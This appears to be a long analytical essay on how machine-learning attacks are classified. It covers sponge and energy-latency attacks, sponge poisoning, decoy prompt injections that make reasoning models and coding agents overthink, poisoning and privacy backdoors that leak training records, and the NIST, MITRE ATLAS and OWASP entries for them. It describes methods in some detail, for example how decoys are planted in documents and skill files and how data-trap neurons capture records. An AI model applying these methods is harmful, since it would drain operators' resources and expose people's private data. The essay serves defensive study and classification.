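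Slowing a model down causes a loss of access only if the delay affects the people using the system. In their survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that the slowdown measured on the model does not by itself determine whether the whole system fails. The outcome also depends on how much spare time the system has, whether delays build up in a queue, whether other users share the hardware, and what the system does when an answer is late.

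### A bill, a battery and a car

Suppose a company pays for its chatbot's model by the token and charges its customers a flat fee. An attacker makes the model use more tokens, which raises the company's bill, but the company has enough capacity to avoid a noticeable delay. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of web security, classifies "economic denial of service" as a violation of availability through resource exhaustion. That classification is misleading when every customer still gets a prompt answer.

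A model can cost more to run without anyone losing access to it. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that polite and wordy messages to ChatGPT cost the company "tens of millions of dollars". Those messages didn't make ChatGPT unavailable. In the chatbot example, the company has lost money, which none of the three security properties covers. If the company later runs out of budget and suspends the service, its customers lose access and the attack becomes an availability attack.

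An attack that drains a device's battery violates availability only when the device shuts down and its owner loses access. Suppose a sensor has a battery meant to last 30 days and uses 60% of its energy to run a vision model. A sponge example that raises the model's energy use by 3% would shorten the battery's life by only about half a day, even if the attacker showed it to the sensor constantly. Tripling the model's energy use would drain the battery in less than 14 days. Every answer until then might be correct and on time, so an investigator who checked only response times would miss the attack.

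In a car, the delay itself can be dangerous. Suppose the car has to react within 100 milliseconds, and detecting objects takes 30 milliseconds and everything else takes 40. An attack that doubles the detection time uses up all the slack, and one that triples it makes the car react 30 milliseconds late. Many object detectors are vulnerable because they propose many boxes and then compare them with one another to remove duplicates. Ten times as many boxes can mean about a hundred times as many comparisons, so an attacker can slow the detector with patterns that produce phantom boxes.

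The attack violates the detector's availability and directly affects the planning software, which is one of the "processes" in the definition by Vassilev and colleagues. Further effects depend on the fallback. If the car slows to a stop and alerts the driver, as Shumailov and colleagues suggest, the passengers temporarily lose the use of the car. If the planner continues with outdated data about the road, the car no longer behaves as intended, which is an integrity failure of the whole vehicle. If the car hits a pedestrian, it injures someone who was never a user of the system. A record of the attack should list that injury as a safety consequence, separately from the property violated.

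Robots controlled by models that combine language and vision face a similar risk. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker places text within view of the robot's camera to make the model reason for too long.

### Building the slowdown into the model

To keep a system slow with sponge examples, an attacker has to keep sending them. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, moved the work to training. As in *BadNets*, the attacker is the outside company that trains the victim's model. The attacker's training procedure minimises

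(prediction error) − λE

where E approximates the number of non-zero values inside the network, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about raising it. The attacker needs to apply the second term to only a small share of the training examples, 5% or 15% in the experiments.

Each internal value a adds a² / (a² + σ) to E, where σ is a small constant. If σ is 0.0001, a value of 0 adds nothing, 0.1 adds 0.99 and 1 adds 0.9999. The attacker can therefore raise E by making many values slightly different from zero, but making them larger adds almost nothing. When Cinà and colleagues also tried the measure from the original gradient search, which rewards large values, energy use fell in 9 of 12 tests and never rose by more than 1%. In one test, a face classifier used about a quarter less energy, and its accuracy fell from 77.1% to 18.9%.

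With their own measure and a high λ, energy use on a simulated zero-skipping chip rose by 22% to 57%, depending on the model and the images. The largest increase was in the same type of face classifier, which lost almost all of the chip's savings. Its accuracy rose from 77.1% to 79.7%, so an accuracy check would have raised no suspicion. If the sensor in the earlier example used 57% more energy to run its model, its battery would last about 22 days instead of 30.

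Sponge poisoning, like a backdoor, spans two stages of the taxonomy, because an attacker inserts the slowdown during training and it takes effect in deployment. But it has no trigger, so every ordinary input activates it and the attacker doesn't have to do anything after training. Vassilev and colleagues describe energy-latency attacks as requiring only query access, which fits sponge examples but not sponge poisoning by an attacker who controls training and never queries the model.

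Cinà and colleagues use both meanings of availability. In their background section, they say that poisoning attacks on availability cause a denial of service by compromising accuracy. Yet they call their own attack an availability violation, although they designed it to preserve accuracy. Two of the coauthors, Biggio and Roli, had defined availability by errors in an earlier grid and left its availability cell for deployment inputs empty.

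The owner can try to repair a poisoned model by continuing training with the sign of λ reversed, which rewards zeros. This restored the face classifier's savings and left its accuracy at 78.7%. On one traffic sign model, it cut energy use by less than 5% and lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.3%. Cinà and colleagues found that a full repair takes about as much computation as training a new model, and the victim had outsourced training because it was too expensive.

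Later attackers found other ways to slow models down. *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) targets models that run on users' devices, where battery life matters most. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, an attack called SkipSponge edits the weights of a trained model without retraining it. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two backdoors, BadReasoner and BadThink, whose triggers make a model reason at excessive length.

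Gu, Gao and colleagues deal with this variety by recording what increases the computation separately from how the attacker causes the increase. In their scheme, a sponge example and a sponge-poisoned model can involve the same bottleneck, even though the attacker triggers it in different ways.

### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, often hidden from the user, before it answers. The model determines the length of this text, so an attacker who makes a question look harder can increase the computation required without lengthening the visible answer.

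*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker plants a decoy problem in a web page or document that the model will read while answering somebody else's question, without changing the question itself. The attacker can test versions of the decoy beforehand on the target or another model and keep the one that produces the most reasoning. The best decoys have many small steps that the model can check. Three models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on Sudoku puzzles, compared with 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

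The attacker also adds a reason to solve the decoy, such as an instruction to include the word "true" in the answer if a calculated value exceeds 7. When asked what year the first human landed on Mars, a model used 384 tokens with a clean article and 10,624 with a decoy planted in it. Both times, it correctly answered that nobody has landed there.

The table gives results for six of the nine models that Kumar and colleagues tested with a general-purpose decoy. The first two columns cover factual questions with a short passage to read, and the last two cover murder mysteries that require several steps of reasoning.

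| Model | Facts: reasoning tokens | Facts: accuracy, before and after | Mysteries: reasoning tokens | Mysteries: accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 46× | 100%, 100% | 6× | 74%, 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 39× | 97%, 97% | 5× | 58%, 66% |
| Grok | 27× | 100%, 90% | 11× | 78%, 72% |
| GPT-5 | 20× | 100%, 99% | 6× | 80%, 74% |
| Claude 3.7 | 20× | 97%, 98% | 3× | 80%, 66% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20× | 100%, 100% | 2× | 58%, 52% |

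The decoy had little effect on most factual answers, which are the clearest cases of a slowdown without errors. On the mysteries, accuracy fell for five of the six models. Each model was tested on only about 50 mysteries, so some of the drops may be chance. Still, an evaluator should measure accuracy under attack before concluding that the attack only slows the model down.

Even when the answer is correct, a model that works the word "true" into it has followed the attacker's instruction. The attack is therefore also a small integrity violation, whether or not anyone notices the extra word.

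A large increase in token use can still cost little per question. On another set of factual questions, the decoy raised GPT-5's reasoning from about 560 to 3,610 tokens. At the $10 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues give, the attack adds about 3 cents per question, or $30 per thousand questions. The application's operator usually pays this, while the user may wait longer for the answer.

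Newer models are still vulnerable. Under attack, Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Some of that difference may be because newer models reason longer even without a decoy.

Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in the skill files of coding agents. Reasoning rose 4.3-fold in Codex, 2.8-fold in Claude Code and 12.7-fold in OpenCode, but all three agents still passed every test of the finished program. Claude Code's output grew more than its reasoning did, from 2,495 to 10,545 tokens, because the agents wrote extra files to solve the decoys.

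Other attackers write the prompt themselves. *Excessive Reasoning Attack on Reasoning LLMs* (2025) lengthened reasoning three- to ninefold with only ten crafted tokens, and *Inducing Overthink* (2026) returned to genetic algorithms to search for prompts that make reasoning models overthink. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles. The shortest averaged 60 tokens and drew responses about 287 times as long as the prompts, but the attack produced only six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary questions did.

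The largest multiples come from agents that call tools repeatedly. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a malicious tool keeps the agent calling it and writing long messages. In one test, an agent used an average of 81,830 tokens per request and succeeded on 96.2% of tasks, compared with 98.1% without the attack. The highest multiple, for a different model and set of tasks, was 658. *Clawdrain* (2026) notes that evaluations of such attacks rarely separate resource use from the correctness of the answer. Both measurements are needed to tell which definition of availability an attack meets.

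### What a limit costs honest users

The simplest defence is to limit how much computation each input can use. Shumailov and colleagues proposed measuring the computation that natural inputs use before the model is deployed, setting a threshold, and returning an error for any input that exceeds it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues simulated how limits on response length affect a server that handles one request at a time. They replaced 10% of the honest requests with their puzzles and varied the limit.

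| Longest response allowed, in tokens | Honest requests per minute, before and after | Change | Attackers' share of computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 9.65, 6.90 | −28.5% | 27.4% |
| 8,000 | 8.69, 5.73 | −34.1% | 43.0% |
| 16,000 | 7.89, 4.36 | −44.7% | 57.2% |
| 32,000 | 8.52, 4.28 | −49.8% | 64.3% |

The attack makes honest users wait longer here, so it violates availability in the ordinary security sense. About ten percentage points of each fall come from the server receiving 10% fewer honest requests, not from the puzzles' length. The rest of each fall is still large, and a tighter limit reduces it but does not eliminate it.

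The simulation understates how much a tight token limit would harm honest users, because its honest requests were short factual questions. On one model, these used an average of 1,394 tokens, compared with 12,662 for honest competition mathematics problems and 19,698 for one version of the attack. A limit high enough to allow the average mathematics answer would let attack requests use just as many tokens, while a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 would cut that answer off. Users with hard problems would then get no usable answer, which is closer to the older meaning of unavailability.

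Detecting the attack would avoid this trade-off, but the two-stage detector that Liu, Wang and colleagues tested flagged only 1.6% of their puzzles. Kumar and colleagues tried removing irrelevant text from the documents before passing them to the model. This eliminated the extra reasoning caused by a decoy woven into the document's content, but accuracy was 30%, compared with 60% without an attack or a filter. The filter had probably removed facts that the model needed.

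*Chatter Attack* (2026) compares several defences on a simulated service. The attack raised one measure of server load from 2.2 to 17.4. Limiting output length reduced it to 6.2, as did monitoring for excessive reasoning. Limiting how often each user could send requests reduced it only to 16.4. Such rate limits are a standard defence against floods of traffic, but these attackers need few requests because each one takes so much computation. Blocking the attacker's network address reduced the load to 7.4, but did not help once the attacker switched between addresses.

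For agents, a limit on each response isn't enough, because token use builds up over many calls. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) instead limit the total number of tokens an agent reads and writes during a task. They report that this contains the attacks and preserves performance on legitimate tasks, provided that the software enforcing the limit is trustworthy.

Where a limit is placed matters as well as its size. Gu, Gao and colleagues distinguish limits on what enters an expensive stage of processing from limits on what leaves it. In a car's object detector, limiting the final list of objects saves little time, because the detector has already compared all the boxes. Limiting the number of boxes before the comparison saves time, but on a crowded street it could discard the box around a real pedestrian.

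## Can corrupting training data be a privacy attack?

An attacker who poisons training data usually wants the trained model to make mistakes, such as misreading a stop sign or blocking legitimate mail. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who instead wants the model to reveal records that other people contributed. This attacker adds examples to the training set once, before training begins, and afterwards can only query the model.

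### A planted tie

The simplest case is a nearest-neighbour classifier. It stores its training records, and to label a new record it finds the k stored records most similar to it and takes a majority vote. Suppose a hospital uses one with k = 3 to label patients as high or low risk. The attacker has a copy of Anna's record, whose correct label is "high", and wants to know whether the hospital's training data includes it. The attacker plants three records:

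1. an exact copy of Anna's record, correctly labelled "high"
2. an exact copy, wrongly labelled "low"
3. a very slightly altered copy, also labelled "low"

The attacker then asks the classifier to label Anna's record.

| Is Anna's record in the training data? | The three nearest records | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Anna's own (high), first copy (high), second copy (low) | High |
| No | First copy (high), second copy (low), altered copy (low) | Low |

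If Anna's record is present, the altered copy is the fourth nearest and gets no vote. Her record breaks the tie between the two exact copies, so a single query reveals whether it is in the training data.

The method assumes that no other stored record is as close to Anna's as the altered copy. If the hospital also holds a duplicate labelled "high", the classifier returns "high" even when the record the attacker is asking about is missing. Near-duplicates cause the same mistake in ordinary membership inference.

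Without the planted records, the attacker might learn nothing. If Anna's record lies in the middle of a large group of similar high-risk patients, removing it doesn't change the classifier's answer on any input. Tramèr and colleagues point out that, without poisoning, nobody could then do better than guessing whether her record was in the training data, but the poisoning attack still works.

### Why correct copies fail

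The attacker needs the model to respond differently depending on whether the target's record is in the training data, so the planted data has to increase the effect of that one record. Planting many correct copies, so that the model memorises the target, would not do this. Two correct copies of Anna's record would outvote any third record, and the classifier would answer "high" whether or not the hospital had hers. A neural network would likewise become very confident about the target in both cases.

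Liu and colleagues measured both effects on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They scored the attacker's advantage from 0 (guessing) to 1 (a perfect attack). Adding eight slightly altered, correctly labelled versions of a vulnerable photograph cut the advantage from 0.55 to 0.11. Records with conflicting labels raised the advantage by 0.24.

### Turning an ordinary photograph into an outlier

Neural networks rarely produce an exact tie, so Tramèr and colleagues made the target look like an outlier. They took 250 random CIFAR-10 photographs and added up to 16 copies of each to the training data, giving every copy of a photograph the same wrong label. If a model is trained to label a certain ship as a frog, its output for that ship changes sharply when the training data also contains the ship with the correct label. The researchers then ran LiRA with 128 shadow models.

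Planting eight copies per target raised the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 7% to 59%, and even one copy raised it to about 12%. Eight copies are about 0.03% of the 25,000 photographs in each training set. To find half of the members, an attacker would wrongly identify 24% of non-members as members without poisoning, but 0.05% with it.

One photograph of a ship shows why. Without poisoning, the model's confidence in "ship" was between 99.99% and 100% if it had trained on the photograph and between 99.98% and 100% if it had not. With 16 planted copies, its confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if it had trained on the photograph and between 0% and 2.4% if it had not. Poisoning lowered confidence in both cases, but any value above 2.4% now indicated membership.

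Poisoning had the largest effect on the photographs that had been hardest to attack. For the hardest 5%, four planted copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1%, no better than guessing, to 43%. For the easiest 5%, the rate was already 73% and poisoning changed it little. Having an unremarkable record therefore doesn't reliably protect a person from the attack.

The planted copies of a photograph must all have the same wrong label. When Tramèr and colleagues gave four copies four different wrong labels, the attack did worse at low false-positive rates than with no poisoning. They did not try to hide the planted photographs, and someone checking the data could look for identical images with conflicting labels.

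A similar method reveals a missing detail in a record. On a dataset of personal and income details, an attacker who planted 16 records per target identified 30% of the women as women, up from 1% with no planted records, at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Without poisoning, the attack did worse than guessing gender from the person's other details, which requires no access to the model.

### Guessing a six-digit secret

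Tramèr and colleagues trained small versions of the language model GPT-2 on about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text and a 125-token passage followed by a random six-digit number. The attacker knew the passage and ranked all million possible numbers by the probability the model assigned to them, after correcting for numbers such as 123456 that are likely under any model.

The attacker planted 64 copies of the passage in the training data, with zeros in place of the true number. The model learned to predict zeros there, so the true number stood out more from other possible numbers. The median number of guesses needed to find it fell from 9,018 to 230.

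That figure also depends on the attacker having chosen the passage that came before the secret. Unusual text, such as computer code, makes whatever follows it easier to extract. An attacker might control the preceding text by supplying a form for the victim to fill in, or by sending a message just before the victim types the secret. When the attacker could not choose the passage and only planted copies of it, the average leak rose from 7.4 to 9.2 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses needed, so planting copies alone reduced the guesses by a factor of about 3.5, compared with a median of 39 for the combined attack.

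### Exposing everyone at once

The attacks above need a target, but Tramèr and colleagues also tried to expose all of the victim's records at once. For this, the attacker had to supply half of the training data, adding 12,500 ordinary photographs, all labelled as the same class, to the victim's 12,500. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the share of the victim's photographs that the attacker identified rose from 9% to 16%. The false-positive rate needed to identify half of them fell from 24% to 3%.

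This gain is much smaller than in the targeted attack, and it takes thousands of times as much planted data. Almost nobody could supply half of the text used to train a large language model, but if two hospitals pool their records to train a model, each might contribute half.

### Poisoners who have not seen the record

In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) corrupted training data to make language models reveal secrets. They assumed that the attacker knows the wording around a secret, such as a sentence giving Alice's social security number, but not the number itself. The attacker plants about 100 versions of the sentence with random numbers. Each begins with a string of tokens computed so that ordinary training on the example makes the model less confident in the random number. The real number, which the victim supplies, then stands out from similar numbers.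 They tested 100 secrets on nine models. After the attack, the models gave the true number a probability above one half for between 54 and 100 of the secrets, compared with none or one before.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attack by an ordinary contributor to a question-and-answer dataset who knows only its subject. The attacker submits normal examples along with requests such as "Please provide a question about" a given topic, each answered with a question. The model learns to answer such requests with questions like those it was trained on, including other contributors' questions. With 50 planted examples, the share of other people's questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% on one model and from 1.90% to 5.85% on another. The best filter they tried missed most of the planted examples,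 which contain no wrong answers.

The method also works without training. Some models for tabular data make predictions from labelled records in their input, without changing any parameters. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *TabPATE*, added mislabelled records to that input and then ran membership inference on the other records. The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 9.9% to 75.4%.

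### Models that capture the data used to fine-tune them

An attacker can also poison the model itself. In a privacy backdoor, the attacker publishes a pretrained model they have tampered with, and a victim fine-tunes it on private data. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) built "data traps", neurons that copy a training record into their own weights.

A trap outputs w·x + b for an input x, or zero if that total is negative. The attacker sets the weights w and the bias b so that very few inputs produce a positive total. When a record does, one step of training changes w by −s·x and b by −s, where s depends on the model's error and the size of the step. Suppose the record is (0.2, 0.7) and s is 10. The weights change by (−2, −7) and the bias by −10. The attacker knows the original values, so dividing the change in the weights by the change in the bias recovers the record.

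Later training steps would normally blur this copy, but if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the same step that creates it lowers the neuron's total by at least 10 on every later input, which is enough to switch the trap off. A neuron that is off stops learning, so the copy remains until training ends. The trap fails if s is negative, which happens when the model classifies the captured record correctly. The attacker makes this unlikely by connecting the trap to the output so strongly that the model's answer becomes almost random whenever the trap fires.

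Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of records in all, with recognisable photographs from an image model and nearly perfect sentences from a text model. The attack required reading the fine-tuned weights, and the backdoors reduced the models' accuracy. With only query access, they could tell with certainty whether the victim had trained on a chosen record, but they reconstructed images only from a simple network.

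Wen and colleagues published another paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), at about the same time. Their tampered models make later membership inference more accurate, and the attacker only needs to query the fine-tuned model.

Query access is now enough to extract whole questions from language models too. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, trained models with a backdoor that made them repeat questions from their training data when given a special instruction. The backdoor survived when a victim fine-tuned the model on new data, and the instruction then extracted the victim's questions. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions exactly, or 94.9% if the attacker knew which words they began with. Some leakage happens without tampering. In one comparison on a smaller model, the instruction recovered 9.1% of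 the questions without the backdoor and 39.6% with it.

In *From Efficiency to Leakage*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted data traps to federated learning, with the central server as the attacker. The server sends participants a small add-on module that reserves a separate neuron for each record. It then recovers 59% to 79% of a participant's records, even when encryption lets it see only the sum of everyone's updates.

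### One attack or two?

Tramèr and colleagues begin from a principle of computer security, that there is no privacy without integrity. For example, someone who can alter an encrypted message and watch how the recipient's system reacts can sometimes decrypt it. Their attacker corrupts the training data, which violates integrity, to learn about other people's records, which violates privacy. A taxonomy that allows only one kind of damage per attack has to leave out one of these violations. Poisoning for privacy also belongs in a cell that Biggio and Roli left empty.

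Poisoning followed by membership inference could be described as two attacks in sequence, each with its own category. That description fits model extraction followed by evasion, because copying a secret model does harm even if the attacker never uses the copy. For it to fit here too, poisoning and membership inference would each have to count as a successful attack on its own.

The poisoning half of these attacks often fails if judged as an attempt to cause errors. Planting mislabelled ships does make the model less reliable on one photograph, which would satisfy an attacker who wanted that error. But the hospital's classifier mislabels Anna only if her record is missing from the training data, so the poisoning causes no error when there is a member to find. Furukawa and Oprea's planted examples teach the model nothing false, and a privacy backdoor works best if the model performs well enough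 that the victim keeps using it.

Membership inference alone already worked on the most exposed CIFAR-10 photographs, and poisoning added little, so it is reasonable to call the combination two attacks. On the least exposed photographs, inference alone was no better than guessing, and it is impossible against a patient in the middle of a group of similar patients. These records leak only when poisoning and inference are combined.

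A defender of the two-part view could answer that a step in a kill chain need not itself be an attack, just as cutting a telephone line is not a burglary, even if a burglar does it first. But if the poisoning is only preparation, there is one attack, and its damage is the leak. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar view of Wen and colleagues' attack, describing its target as membership information rather than the model's behaviour.

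The damage entry should therefore be privacy, or confidentiality if the records are a company's secrets, and the means entry should be the corrupted data or model. A team that treats poisoning only as a threat to integrity may test whether the model still gives correct answers, which would miss many of these attacks.

### Which protections still hold

Differential privacy still protects against this attack, because its guarantee also covers poisoned datasets. With ε = 1, an attacker can identify at most about 0.27% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, however many mislabelled copies they plant. Tramèr and colleagues identified 59% on models without this protection.

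They tested a substitute for differential privacy that takes less compute and caps how much any one example can contribute to the training error. A moderate cap made the targeted attack much weaker, and planting more than one copy weakened it further. The cap did not stop the untargeted attack, and ordinary membership inference still worked well.

Large values of ε are riskier than they used to seem. Developers have accepted values above 8 because they assumed that real attacks leak much less than the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr built a backdoor that concentrates a target record's whole effect on a few weights, and the leak they measured came close to the limit. A developer who fine-tunes a model from an untrusted source therefore needs an ε that would be acceptable in the worst case.

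Al Mamun and colleagues' results don't support their claim that their attack gets around differential privacy. The researchers ranked many candidate numbers by the probability the model assigned to each, rather than prompting the model for the secret. The true number came first only when the training noise was so low that ε was infinite, meaning there was no privacy guarantee. At ε = 10, it was only among the top 100 candidates. The experiment does show that adding a little noise to training doesn't necessarily provide a useful guarantee.

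Zhang and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced the leak from their backdoored models but often made the models much less useful. Wahdany and colleagues proposed a version of it for models that read records from their input. It lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 71.2% at ε = 10 and to 55.6% at ε = 1. Guessing would give about 50%. They tested it only against an attacker who adds no records, though the guarantee should cover poisoning too.

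Wen and colleagues recommend checksums as an easier precaution. A checksum lets a user verify that a downloaded file matches the publisher's original. This exposes a copy that somebody altered and re-uploaded, but it doesn't help if the original publisher planted the backdoor.

Secure multiparty computation gives less protection than it may appear to. It uses cryptography to let two hospitals train a model on their combined records without showing each other the records. The protocol guarantees that neither hospital learns more than the finished model reveals. That guarantee is strong for some calculations. For example, if two millionaires use such a protocol to find out who is richer, the result reveals one bit, whatever numbers they enter. But what a neural network reveals depends on its training data, so a dishonest hospital can follow every step of the protocol and still choose its own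 records to make the model reveal more about the other hospital's.

*Helen* (2019), a system for joint training, acknowledges that even protocols built to withstand dishonest participants cannot stop them from choosing false inputs. *SafeNet* (2022) notes that the protocols do not guarantee anything about what the output reveals, which is why some researchers combine them with differential privacy. The hospitals need that combination because the encryption that keeps their records secret also prevents either one from inspecting the other's data for poison.

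## How do published frameworks file these attacks?

Security teams usually classify an attack by looking it up in a published framework and using the name they find there. Vassilev and colleagues organise NIST's taxonomy mainly by what the attacker damages. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, organises its *ATLAS* catalogue (2020) by the steps of an attack, and the July 2026 version lists 16 steps. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks the ten most serious risks to applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition on 3 August, replacing the 2025 edition.

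The table gives the exact entry names for the five attacks. The NIST column shows only the last digits of each identifier, so .023 stands for NISTAML.023. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from an entry's title and scope.

| Attack | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | MITRE ATLAS (July 2026) | OWASP 2025 | OWASP 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Backdoor Poisoning (.023): integrity; for generative systems also privacy | Training Data Poisoning or Poison AI Model, then Insert Backdoor Trigger | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning* |
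| Model extraction | Model Extraction (.031): privacy, predictive systems only | Train Proxy via Replication; Extract AI Model | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption* |
| Membership inference | Membership Inference (.033): privacy | Infer Training Data Membership | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure* | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure* |
| Sponge example | Energy-latency (.014): availability, predictive systems only | Resource-Intensive Queries; Denial of AI Service | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption* |
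| Poisoning that exposes other people's data | Backdoor Poisoning (.023) under privacy, generative systems only* | Training Data Poisoning, then Infer Training Data Membership* | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning* | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning* |

### NIST: one technique under several goals

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy opens with an index of attacks, which NIST added to help practitioners communicate more consistently. Most of the index's headings are kinds of damage. Because one technique can do several kinds of damage, the index lists some techniques more than once. In the half on generative systems, 13 identifiers appear a total of 20 times.

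Indirect prompt injection (.015) appears under availability, integrity and privacy. An instruction hidden on a web page could make an assistant stall, give a false answer or send out a private file, depending on what the attacker wrote. Ordinary prompt injection (.018) appears under those three headings and misuse, which covers getting round a developer's restrictions on harmful use.

Vassilev and colleagues have two ways of numbering attacks that they list in more than one category. Backdoor poisoning keeps the identifier .023 wherever it appears, while model poisoning is .011 under availability, .026 under integrity and .051 under supply chain. If an incident report gives only ".026", readers can therefore tell what the attacker damaged. They can't tell from ".023" alone in a report on a language model, since the backdoor might have produced false answers or leaked training data.

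The lists for predictive and generative systems also differ in ways that affect the five cases. A backdoor counts as a privacy threat only in a generative system, although data traps can capture photographs from an image classifier. No kind of poisoning is listed under privacy for predictive systems. Vassilev and colleagues say that they focus there on privacy compromises that can occur at deployment. This includes the queries in a poisoning attack on a classifier, but not the planted records that make the queries work.

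Model extraction and energy-latency attacks are listed only under predictive AI, so the generative list has no "Model Extraction" entry to cover a rival distilling a company's language model. A web page decoy that makes a reasoning model think for too long fits most naturally under availability, as indirect prompt injection. That label records how the decoy reached the model but not that it worked by using up computation.

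The index lists "Supply Chain Attacks" alongside availability, integrity and privacy, but the supply chain is a route into the system rather than a property that an attack violates. NIST's main figure has no circle for it. A supplier who tampers with a traffic sign model so that it misreads stop signs has used the supply chain to violate integrity. The attack fits both .026 and .051, so anyone who adds up incidents by heading will count it twice.

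NIST announced on 3 June 2025 that page x of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues contains an error, so the index calls for some caution. That page holds the whole predictive list and the start of the generative one. The notice refers readers to a separate list of potential updates, which is worth checking before building a database on these identifiers. The placements for predictive systems are more reliable than the identifiers, because the main figure puts the same attacks under the same three goals. The body text also repeats the identifier for energy-latency attacks. The two model poisoning identifiers on page x that encode a goal, .011 and .026, are worth checking in the sections on those attacks.

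### ATLAS: one method at several steps

ATLAS distinguishes tactics, which are an attacker's immediate aims, from techniques, which are ways of achieving them. It has 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact, and links each technique to at least one. "Poison AI Model", for example, falls under both attack preparation and persistence (keeping access to the system). "Evade AI Model" falls under three tactics, since fooling a model can let an attacker in, hide them from a detector or be the damage itself.

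MITRE gives extraction two entries instead of linking one technique to two tactics. "Train Proxy via Replication" belongs to the tactic AI Attack Staging, and "Extract AI Model" belongs to Exfiltration. The entries describe the attack in nearly the same words and differ only in what the attacker does next. In the first, the attacker uses the copy to prepare inputs that fool the original, and in the second, the attacker avoids paying for queries or steals intellectual property.

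The two entries clearly separate the spammer from the thief, but an analyst must know the attacker's motive to choose between them, and can't do so from the query logs alone. Both descriptions also cover only attackers who train a copy. Someone who solves three equations for a spam filter's weights has extracted the model without training anything, so the attack matches the second entry's name but not its description.

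A large distillation campaign can also fit other entries. "AI Service Proxies", under Resource Development, covers services that resell access to AI models, and MITRE cites Anthropic's report on distillation there. "AI Intellectual Property Theft", under Impact, covers the owner's loss. A record of one campaign can therefore include three or four entries, each for a different part of what happened. This helps investigators reconstruct events but makes attacks harder to count.

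Backdoors suit this arrangement well because insertion and activation have separate entries. But MITRE describes the trigger in the activation entry, "Insert Backdoor Trigger", as something the attacker adds, and marks the entry as applying only to predictive AI. The entry doesn't fit a case where an employee types a file path that happens to set off a backdoor in a coding agent.

MITRE's entry for "triggered" prompt injection, elsewhere in the catalogue, fits that situation better. It covers malicious instructions that take effect after a user's action or an event in the victim's environment. An innocent person can therefore trigger an instruction planted in a document, whereas the corresponding entry for a poisoned model assumes that the attacker both poisons the model and supplies the trigger.

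ATLAS also covers attacks that only run up a bill. MITRE created the subtechnique "Resource-Intensive Queries" in March 2026 and names sponge examples in it. Its parent technique is "Cost Harvesting", which is meant to cause the victim financial harm. "Denial of AI Service" covers attempts to degrade or shut down a service, including with inputs that demand a lot of useless computation. The chatbot company with a higher bill but no delays has suffered cost harvesting but not denial of service. If the attack also causes a queue, both entries apply, and MITRE acknowledges that cost harvesting can make a service unavailable.

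"Modify AI Model Architecture" also covers slowdowns built into a model, since MITRE lists operations that require more computation among its possible effects. Sponge poisoning changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so "Poison AI Model" is the closer match. MITRE defines that entry broadly enough to include any change in a model's "behavior or performance".

Membership inference has a single entry under Exfiltration. MITRE says the attack may reveal personal information and protected intellectual property, so the entry covers both the patient and the manufacturer without separating them. The entry also includes inferring "global characteristics" of the training data, which Vassilev and colleagues list separately as property inference. For poisoning that makes membership inference easier, an analyst has to chain two techniques. The description of "Training Data Poisoning" mentions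 targeted errors, biased or unsafe behaviour, worse performance and backdoors, but not the exposure of other contributors' records. The chain records both events in order, but not that the poisoning made the leak possible.

### OWASP: one place for each risk

OWASP groups attacks by the weakness they exploit. Because its list is a ranking, OWASP has a reason to avoid repetition. If extraction appeared under two entries, it would be unclear which one should receive its votes and incidents.

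OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) describes the weakness as an application that lets users run excessive, uncontrolled queries. The entry covers resource-intensive queries, "denial of wallet" (running up a victim's bill), model extraction and training a rival on a model's output. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2025 edition dropped model theft as a separate entry. The heading therefore groups attackers who send sponge examples to waste computation with attackers who steal a model by collecting its answers.

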